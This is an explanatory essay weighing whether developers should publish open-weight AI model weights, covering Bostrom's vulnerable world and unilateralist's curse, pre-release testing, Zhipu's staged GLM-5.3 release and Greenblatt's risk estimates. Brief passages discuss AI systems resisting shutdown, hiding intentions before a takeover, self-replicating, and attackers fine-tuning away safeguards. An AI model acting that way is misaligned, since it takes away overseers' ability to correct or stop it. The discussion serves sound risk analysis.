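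A company's business model doesn't always predict its position. OpenAI signed the letter days after Axios described the company as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But signing required little of OpenAI, since the letter does not commit any company to publish anything.

A financial interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, because people with money at stake may notice convenient evidence and overlook the rest without lying. But the interest doesn't show that the claim is false. Nvidia has a financial interest in the claim that open models help defenders, and an open model did help Hugging Face. Anthropic has a financial interest in the claim that nobody can recall published weights, yet Nvidia itself signed a letter conceding that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

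Admissions that run against a company's interest deserve extra weight. The signatories made one about irreversibility, and Amodei made another when he agreed that open weights strengthen competition, including with his own company. On safeguards and defence, each company's opinion tends to suit its business, so independent evidence is especially valuable. When OpenAI published its 37-page report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released their own 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

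## The case that survival comes before freedom and profit

Some opponents of open release accept that it has these benefits but think one possible cost outweighs them. If someone used a published model to destroy humanity, nobody would be left to enjoy free software or cheaper AI. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some future model could let a small group cause an existential catastrophe.
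2. Publishing its weights would put it within reach of such a group for good.
3. Withholding the weights would lower that risk.
4. No gain in freedom or revenue makes up for the loss of humanity.
5. Therefore, developers should not publish the weights of such a model.

The first three premises are factual and the fourth is about values, so people can care about humanity's survival as much as anyone and still reject the conclusion. They may expect another developer to publish an equally dangerous model anyway, in which case withholding this one would achieve little. Or they may share Howard's fear that restrictions would create an imbalance of power so severe that it destroys society.

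The fourth premise also doesn't fully support the conclusion. It compares freedom with the loss of humanity, but a developer who withholds a model gives up some freedom and revenue for certain and only lowers the chance of that loss. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how much the chance falls.

### Lessig, Hinton and Bengio

Lawrence Lessig is an unexpected supporter of restrictions. He founded Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work, and used to sit on the board of the Free Software Foundation. In a 2024 Transformer interview, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compared an open-weight model to "a bomb that you're making available for free", with no sure way to defuse it. He especially worried that someone might instruct a powerful system to protect itself against anyone trying to switch it off.

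Lessig called it "obviously fallacious" to argue that openness will make AI safer because it made software safer. He said that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb, and that people can believe in GNU/Linux, the free operating system, without wanting every risk open to the world. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks openness always improves security, but it doesn't show that AI models are like bombs. Unlike a bomb, an open-weight model can be used to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face has done.

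Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in February 2024 that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain, because malicious people could fine-tune them (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, 2024). He thought economic incentives had made it impossible to slow AI development, and wanted regulators to concentrate on keeping large models closed instead. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026).

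In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio asks whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He suggests that anyone who finds the answer obvious should think twice about publishing the weights of an AI system with human-level abilities or better. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, takes the opposite view of open models. Bengio says it is painful for him to ask whether sharing knowledge is always good, because open science has achieved so much.

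He also answers the claim that good people with AI would defeat bad people with AI because there are more of them. He argues that greater numbers don't help much if the attacker has the advantage. An attacker could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it without warning, and the disease would spread while defenders searched for a cure. Armies have mostly avoided such weapons because they might infect their own side, but that risk would not deter an AI system or a person trying to eliminate humanity. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio pointed out that a few people might want humanity gone.

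The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published an earlier and more formal version of the case. Writing a few months after Llama 2's release, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) examined the benefits and risks of open release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* and looked for other ways to obtain the benefits. According to Open Future's summary, they concluded that some models likely to appear in the near future might carry extreme risks that outweighed the benefits, and that developers should not open-source those models. They also recommended that governments enforce safety measures through licensing, liability law and fines.

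### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The first premise depends on whether a technology could make mass destruction easy enough for a small group. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this possibility by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

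Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which glass, metal and a battery would have been enough.

Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, students would have wondered what it was hiding, and some would have worked it out. Foreign scientists would have discovered it independently. The authorities could then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many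 cities, and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
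- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the people in the last group the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would be impossible to deter. They threaten civilisation only if they get the means to destroy it.

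Bostrom estimates that halving the number of potential attackers would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It might be one, a hundred or many thousands. Halving the supply helps only if the required number lies between half the supply and all of it. If a single attacker is enough, for example, the remaining half can still do the harm. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, so if the required number is about equally likely to fall within any factor of ten across a range spanning three to six of them, halving the supply makes a difference in 5 to 10 percent of cases.

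Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. That many deaths would be far worse than any war in history, but they would not be an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if the first premise is false.

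### What this means for a general-purpose tool

An AI model is a general-purpose tool that might help someone find or use a black ball, whereas an easy nuclear bomb would itself be one. Bostrom argues that a technology can devastate civilisation if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. He imagines a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could produce in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. He expects that, with the world as it is, some group would probably use it within a few years. A model might therefore enable catastrophe by bringing such a project within reach of a few small teams, without turning every malicious person into an expert.

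A model with many uses is also harder to judge and restrict. Its developer has to look for dangerous abilities in biology, computer security and other fields, and missing even one could lead to disaster. If the same abilities help people develop both vaccines and weapons, withholding the weights keeps them from vaccine researchers as well as weapon makers.

People can still use a tool when only a few are allowed to hold it. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, who would then not need to buy their own synthesis machines. Closed AI models work the same way, though monitored access gives users less privacy and independence.

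The second premise is that release would make the dangerous ability permanently available. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, points out that better safeguards on new models do nothing for old ones, and that a biological weapon could be as deadly in 2035 as it is now. But the danger from a model can diminish even if no one recalls it. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, and one closes when people develop affordable protection against it. The model would still be available, but it would no longer be enough to cause a catastrophe.

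For this reason, withholding a model's weights can be worthwhile even if it only delays the danger. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, since better vaccines are much more useful before an epidemic than after it. He also thinks screening people can help while a dangerous technology still requires scarce skills or equipment. A model that supplies the missing skills to anyone who downloads it could end that period early.

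Some of Bostrom's reasoning counts against the third premise. He considers censorship a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover suppressed ideas. If several companies can build a dangerous model, one company's restraint may delay the spread of such models only briefly. A large model is harder to reproduce than a simple physical trick because training it takes a great deal of computing power, but other developers can train one with similar abilities.

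### The alternative of watching everyone

If dangerous tools are everywhere, the remaining general defence is to watch the people who might use them. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI systems monitor the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that, at about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global economic output. He does not recommend the system, and he deliberately omits the objections to surveillance from his analysis.

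*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026) applies this problem to open-weight models. The essay describes an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected that terrorists who used an open-weight model to build a biological weapon would probably be caught, because governments would have far more powerful AI systems capable of unprecedented surveillance. The author replied that risks from open models are already emerging, but that kind of surveillance doesn't exist and no country could impose it on the world alone. The author finds both the risks and such surveillance troubling, considers open models an important public good and did not support regulating them at the time.

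Restricting the release of some models might also protect freedom. If an extremely dangerous model were already public, governments might respond by monitoring everyone who owned powerful computers. Someone who cares mainly about freedom might then prefer that a few companies had kept the weights of some models private. That preference would be reasonable only if the restrictions worked, because otherwise people could end up with both the restrictions and the monitoring.

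Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns that relying too much on governance is dangerous.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. This is far from showing that such an attack could end humanity.

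### The unilateralist's curse

Even if all developers wanted to keep dangerous models private, one of them might release such a model by mistake, and everyone would then have it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations like this, in which each member of a group can take an action that affects everybody. It gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

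The problem resembles the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that the bidder who most overestimates an object's value at an auction is likely to win and pay too much. Similarly, when any developer can publish a model, the one who most underestimates its danger is likely to publish first. Whether the whole world is exposed to the model then depends on the most optimistic estimate, even if the average estimate is accurate.

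Suppose five laboratories each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41 percent. For *N* laboratories that each have an independent chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

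| Number of laboratories | Chance of a release if each errs 10% of the time | Chance of a release if each errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |

For five laboratories to be as safe together as one laboratory with a 10 percent error rate, each would have to reduce its error rate to about 2 percent.

These figures are illustrative and assume that the laboratories make mistakes independently. In practice, laboratories often use similar tests and may share blind spots. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would stay at 10 percent. The real figure would probably lie between the two extremes. Some laboratories may also be much less careful than others, and adding one careless laboratory raises the risk more than adding several cautious ones.

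The curse can arise without greed or bias. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, everyone wants what is best for humanity, and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The optimists have more influence because only they act. Commercial pressure to release would make matters worse. Honest disagreement about AI models is easy to find. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which proposes rules for deciding on releases, predicts that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model because they tolerate different amounts of risk.

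Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", by which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They can share and discuss evidence, or demand a larger margin of safety. In one version of their mathematical model, which measures benefit in units of the typical error, a sole developer should proceed if it estimates a benefit above zero. With two developers, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Developers could also accept a majority vote, or defer to an institution with authority over all of them. In 1974 American biologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference the next year produced guidelines.

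National laws would only partly solve the problem, because the country with the most permissive law would determine which models are available worldwide. An American law against releasing a certain kind of model would not stop a Chinese company from publishing an equivalent one.

One objection to the principle is that people who ignored the majority have also done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection in its title, and Bostrom and colleagues consider it too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They add that scholars in past centuries may have been too obedient for other reasons, so the curse usefully offset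 their caution. Neither reply shows that acting alone is usually harmful. But the case for caution is stronger when releasing a model might help someone kill millions of people, because nobody could reverse the mistake and no later success could make up for it.

The curse also works in reverse when every member of a group can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group will reject some things it should have accepted. Requiring every government to approve each open-weight release would prevent some good releases. A majority vote avoids both problems better than letting any member act alone or giving every member a veto.

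### How far the argument goes

Lessig, Hinton and Bengio were mostly worried about future models. Lessig said in 2024 that existing ones were unlikely to pose a significant risk. Bengio wrote that year that open release might be doing more good than harm to safety, because it let academics study AI systems that did not yet seem powerful enough for a catastrophe. Lessig and Bengio both accepted that whether a model is safe to release depends on what it can do. Open-weight models have improved greatly since 2024, so neither statement settles whether it is safe to publish the models of late 2026.

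They also recognise that restrictions would take away some benefits. Lessig told Transformer that developing countries would get access to AI only through open-source projects. In his 2025 talk, Bengio called open weights "not a black and white thing" and said that his own research group used them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, he and his co-authors expect a good future to include both open-weight and proprietary models. The fourth premise covers only freedom and revenue, so it omits other benefits, such as better medical care in countries that can't afford a closed model.

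Those who put survival first also don't think companies should hold dangerous models without supervision. Bengio acknowledges that users can misuse closed models too, and he fears that the few organisations able to train the most advanced systems will gain immense power. He wants elected governments, not chief executives, to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. He also proposes that these organisations share control with representatives of the public and give trusted researchers access that does not let them copy the code. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* that Bengio argued in April 2026 that Mythos showed an urgent need for international institutions. Howard's objection about "haves" and "have-nots" therefore applies fully to a world in which a few companies make all the decisions, but less to the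 arrangement Bengio wants, if governments can create it.

Lessig's opposition is conditional as well. He named three things that might remove his worry: hardware switches that could shut down a dangerous model, safeguards that users couldn't strip from published weights, and better ways to control AI systems. In 2024 he said none of them existed.

None of this identifies the point at which a model becomes too dangerous. Lessig wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that the benefit of publishing weights has to be weighed against the risk of misuse, and that "at some point, that risk is clearly too great" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*). *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which Thinking Machines Lab published weeks after releasing two open-weight models, accepts that the risks of misuse are real and that release is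 irreversible. But the company thinks it can test for those risks and choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports.

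## The case for deciding release by release

Lessig's warning does not specify when the risk becomes too great or who should decide that a model has reached that point. People who would judge each release on the evidence disagree about both questions, and about when to step in. Some want tests before publication, and some developers publish after a delay. The blogger Scott Alexander would wait for a small disaster before stepping in. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks a release could lead to many deaths and still do more good than harm.

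### Testing before release

In his July 2026 reply to the open letter, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). Amodei welcomed proposals to exempt the weaker models that start-ups and universities build. He wants to test whether openness adds danger instead of assuming an answer. He thinks banning American companies from using Chinese open models would be pointless, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them. For the same reason, testing would have to be global. He thinks China might agree to it, at least for biological weapons, because they threaten China too.

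Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, finds this position ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei does not say which test results should block a release. Anthropic's policy would soon stop every leading open release if any dangerous ability disqualifies a model, but it might allow many if good safeguards or well-prepared defenders can make up for that ability.

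Tests are also better at finding danger than at ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state weapons programme. Many results will therefore be inconclusive, and the outcome will depend on who has the burden of proof. Doubtful models will be published if a regulator must prove danger, whereas developers who must prove safety may be unable to publish any strong models.

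Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would allow open release only where developers provide credible evidence that the risks can be managed, and they expect most models to pass. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run experiments but not copy the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

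*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes leaving the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity and with intelligence agencies that can supply classified information. At present each developer decides alone. The paper points out that OpenAI tested a deliberately misused version of gpt-oss before publishing it, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

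Approved downloads are the weakest part of the scheme, as the LLaMA leak showed. The more people hold a copy, the more likely one of them leaks it or has it stolen. A sandbox avoids this problem, but researchers then depend on the developer for access.

Thinking Machines Lab's release of Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026 shows how a developer can decide today whether to publish a model's weights. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

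That is a sensible test of marginal risk, but the standard can slip over time because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release added 5 percent to the total risk, each would look minor, but ten in a row would raise the risk by 63 percent. Developers therefore also need a limit on total risk.

### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. The company wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Zhipu planned to spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safeguards while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A researcher at Concordia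 AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

A delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the model. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists two Chinese universities and several Chinese security firms among Zhipu's partners. With the model's help they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. But Zhipu's public ledger showed that it had disclosed only 53 of them at the time, according to baeke.info (2026). The other 2,383 were under embargo, which usually means the finders keep the details secret while the software's makers prepare a repair. The ledger does not show how many flaws remained open on 28 August. Still, two weeks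 is a short time to repair thousands of flaws, and users then have to install the repairs. Anyone who downloaded the model could start looking for the same flaws.

Zhipu also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with a downloaded copy. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after release. By early September, Hugging Face had counted 410,074 downloads in a month, and other people had published 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

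The delay applied only to the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, lists the model as available through paid subscriptions and an API while the weights were still to come. This stage could be useful in itself, because a developer can see how people misuse a hosted model and block those who do. The Batch contrasts Zhipu's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

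Zhipu announced the two-week schedule while it was still testing. A delay like this helps defenders prepare, but it protects people from an unacceptably dangerous model only if the developer is willing to cancel the release. Thinking Machines Lab says its release stages do not automatically end in publication, but it has not yet decided what evidence should stop a release. Two weeks would also help much less against a biological threat. Amodei expects defences against an engineered virus to take years.

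### Two procedures for developers

Two papers from 2026, both with roots in Beijing, try to make these decisions more systematic. Zhang wrote the earlier one as a master's project at Tsinghua University and posted it in August. It addresses developers' frequent failure to say which attackers they have in mind when they test a model. A finding that the model gives attackers little help depends on that choice. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly published no such descriptions.

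Zhang proposes describing each imagined attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five levels. The table shows the two ends of each scale.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types requests into an existing app | Extends what the field thought possible |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Mastery, with the ability to innovate |
| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more |
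| Equipment | What anyone can get | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

The developer chooses a level for every attribute before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. It designs the test to match, for example by recruiting participants with the chosen knowledge and giving them the chosen amount of time. Two laboratories can then tell whether they tested against the same kind of attacker. The levels allow 12,500 combinations, so a developer still has to decide which few matter most. Zhang leaves staged release and the acceptable level of risk to future work.

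Concordia AI and Zhipu take up those questions in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they published in November. They divide the work into six steps:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model and what accidents it could cause.
2. Set "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings.
3. Test the worst that a modified copy could do, and compare it with what people can already do using other tools.
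4. Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Green means publishing the weights, yellow means a staged or restricted release, and red means suspending the release.
5. Reduce the risk, mainly before publication, because few controls work afterwards.
6. Assign responsibilities to the developer and to the companies that host or adapt the model.

A developer sets the thresholds by considering the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which it will run. It weighs these against society's capacity to withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year and acceptable later, once laboratories that make DNA screen their orders better. But published weights reach every country at once, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared countries as well as its own.

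The framework also shows why considering only one type of attacker is not enough. Novices may lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can remove them once and publish the modified model for novices to use. Concordia AI and Zhipu therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

Concordia AI and Zhipu give no numerical limits and would let developers classify their own models, so their framework is a checklist for careful companies and does little to restrain careless ones. Zhipu also has an interest in how people judge its model GLM-5.3, the framework's example of staged release. The framework leaves out loss of control because Concordia AI and Zhipu see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though they say they will add the risk if such evidence appears. Lessig's worry about a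 system that resists being switched off suggests that leaving it out is too hasty, since nobody can switch off every copy of a published model.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander is neutral about open weights. He doubts that open release of the strongest models can last, but he does not think people who worry about AI should use their influence to fight it now. He thinks the public resents paying to prepare for a disaster, then demands action as soon as one happens, and he cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the Hugging Face breach. He concludes that people should push for early action only when it would be too late to act after the first small disaster.

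He thinks hacking fails this test. If criminals used open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. Biological terrorism worries him more, but most such attackers have been incompetent. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. He argues that before AI makes these attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective. An attack that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he expects even that to alarm governments into banning the models.

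An AI takeover is different because the AI would be a clever adversary with reason to hide its intentions until it could win. There might be no small disaster first, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. Alexander therefore supports acting early. He doesn't think open weights add much to the risk, because the best closed models are about six months ahead of them. If those closed models were safe, they could help people prepare for dangerous open ones.

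He grants one serious objection. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the time AI doubles their effectiveness and the time it multiplies it by a thousand. The chance of getting no warning depends on how fast AI improves. In an invented example, serious attempts occur at random, once every two years on average. Going from a factor of two to a factor of a thousand takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the warning period lasts three years and the chance of getting no warning is about 22 percent. If each takes one month, the period shrinks to nine months and the chance rises to about 69 percent.

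Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. In the faster example, four times as many attempts would bring the chance of no warning back down to 22 percent. He also expects hacking alone to get people's attention. That seems plausible, but governments might respond to a wave of hacking by repairing software without addressing biological risks.

A larger problem is that a ban would not remove the models people had already downloaded. Alexander's approach works only if the models available at the time of the small disaster, including any published while governments were deciding how to respond, cannot cause a much larger one. The approach is therefore safer for hacking, where defenders can repair systems after an attack, than for biology, where a model already in circulation might be enough for the next attempt.

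Waiting could also hurt supporters of open models. Özcan and colleagues warn that a single major misuse could turn the public against openness altogether. A panicked government might ban harmless models along with dangerous ones, whereas rules written in advance could distinguish between them. Alexander thinks supporters of open weights deserve the chance to prove him wrong, though he acknowledges that this could end up destroying the world.

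### Accepting deaths to reduce a larger risk

Greenblatt made his argument in 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. He estimated that publishing the weights of models that could give such help would kill about 100,000 more people a year than if only well-protected closed models had the ability. This figure is an average over possible outcomes. In most years there would be no disaster, but there would be a small chance of an enormous one.

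He started from Covid, which he said killed about 30 million people, and thought that publishing such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his figure of 100,000 implies an increase of about 0.3 points, or some chance of much worse pandemics. He considered the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent people would try. He valued the losses at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open release would be as large.

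Even so, he thought publication would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 percent, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity on average, through takeover and other causes. With open weights, safety researchers outside the big companies could fine-tune the models, study versions without refusals and examine their internal workings. More people would also see what AI can do, which might lead them to take the risks seriously.

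Twenty percent of the world's roughly eight billion people is 1.6 billion. To make up for 100,000 deaths, publication would have to reduce that expected toll by only about one part in 16,000. This is how Greenblatt could accept so many deaths and still think the benefits were greater. The argument's main weakness is that nobody can measure an effect that small. If publication instead raised the expected toll by one part in 16,000, it would double the harm. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights might raise the toll by helping outsiders to build more powerful AI.

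The benefit to research is also in doubt. A commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and worked mostly with much smaller models. If so, developers could support most of this research by publishing small models and holding back the largest ones. Greenblatt himself wrote that the case for publication would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Thinking Machines Lab includes such access as one of its stages before release. Giving researchers access would not make the public more aware of AI's abilities, but demonstrations and published test results might, without giving anyone the weights.

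Greenblatt did not campaign for releasing these models. He described their release as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He thought a company that released one would be acting aggressively towards everyone else unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. But he advised people mainly worried about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases, partly because open models are popular and opposing them would lose supporters. He still wanted companies to keep their safety promises, test their models properly and remove virology from the training data of models they planned to publish.

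His argument applied only to models below certain levels of ability. He expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half, copy themselves and survive without human help, or greatly accelerate the development of biological weapons. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote, so his conclusion about the models of 2025 applies to the strongest models of late 2026 only if tests show that they are still below those limits.

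## How much a release adds to the danger from biological weapons

Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 extra deaths a year depended on a guess about how many more people could make a biological weapon if they had a capable model without safeguards. Researchers have tried to replace such guesses with measurements. Some gave models biology questions, others watched volunteers work with and without AI, and OpenAI trained a copy of one of its models to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the original. The results vary widely, partly because the studies compare the models with different baselines.

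### Six steps for judging what a release adds

Measuring marginal risk requires a baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted a method from computer security to do this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their example is a language model that gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The model may seem dangerous when considered alone, but may seem to change nothing to someone who finds the same information on the internet.

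Their method has six steps. The table describes each step and shows what Kapoor and colleagues found when they checked a 2023 study by Gopal and co-authors. That study warned that people without training could use AI to obtain and create such pathogens.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | What the 2023 study provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | A clear description |
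| 2. Existing risk | How likely such an attack is without open models | Nothing |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stands in the attacker's way | A partial account that left out controls on buying materials |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add to the internet and closed models | No comparison with either |
| 5. New defences | How easily society could respond | Proposals, but no evidence that they would work |
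| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | Nothing |

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found gaps in six, though they did not call those six wrong. A study that never compares a model with the internet leaves open whether the model adds danger. They also cited two experiments in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Both experiments date from early 2024 or before, so the models they tested are now far out of date.

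Step 4 is the hardest to apply because it depends on whether an attacker could use a closed model instead. Publishing an open model adds little danger if people can easily get around the safeguards on an equally capable closed model, but it may add a great deal if those safeguards work, even if the open model is weaker. Kapoor and colleagues therefore wanted analysts to examine the safeguards instead of assuming that closed models are safe. They also acknowledged that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, since it does not weigh the risk against the benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

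### How small additions accumulate

The *International AI Safety Report* raises the main objection to judging each release by its marginal risk, which is that small increases add up over many releases. Suppose developers publish 100 models, and each release adds an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Keeping the total below 1 percent would require each release to add no more than about 0.01 percent.

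The total depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the 100 models can all do much the same things, anyone who wants to misuse one has what they need after the first release, and the other 99 add little, so the total could stay close to 0.1 percent. A developer who publishes a near-copy of an existing model can reasonably say that the release makes hardly any difference.

New models are usually better than earlier ones, and each one raises the baseline for judging the next. Also comparing each model with what people could do at a fixed date, such as two years earlier, would show how much the whole series has added to their abilities.

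### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, is the most thorough public attempt to measure marginal risk before a release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted that developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Those refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker would modify the model first.

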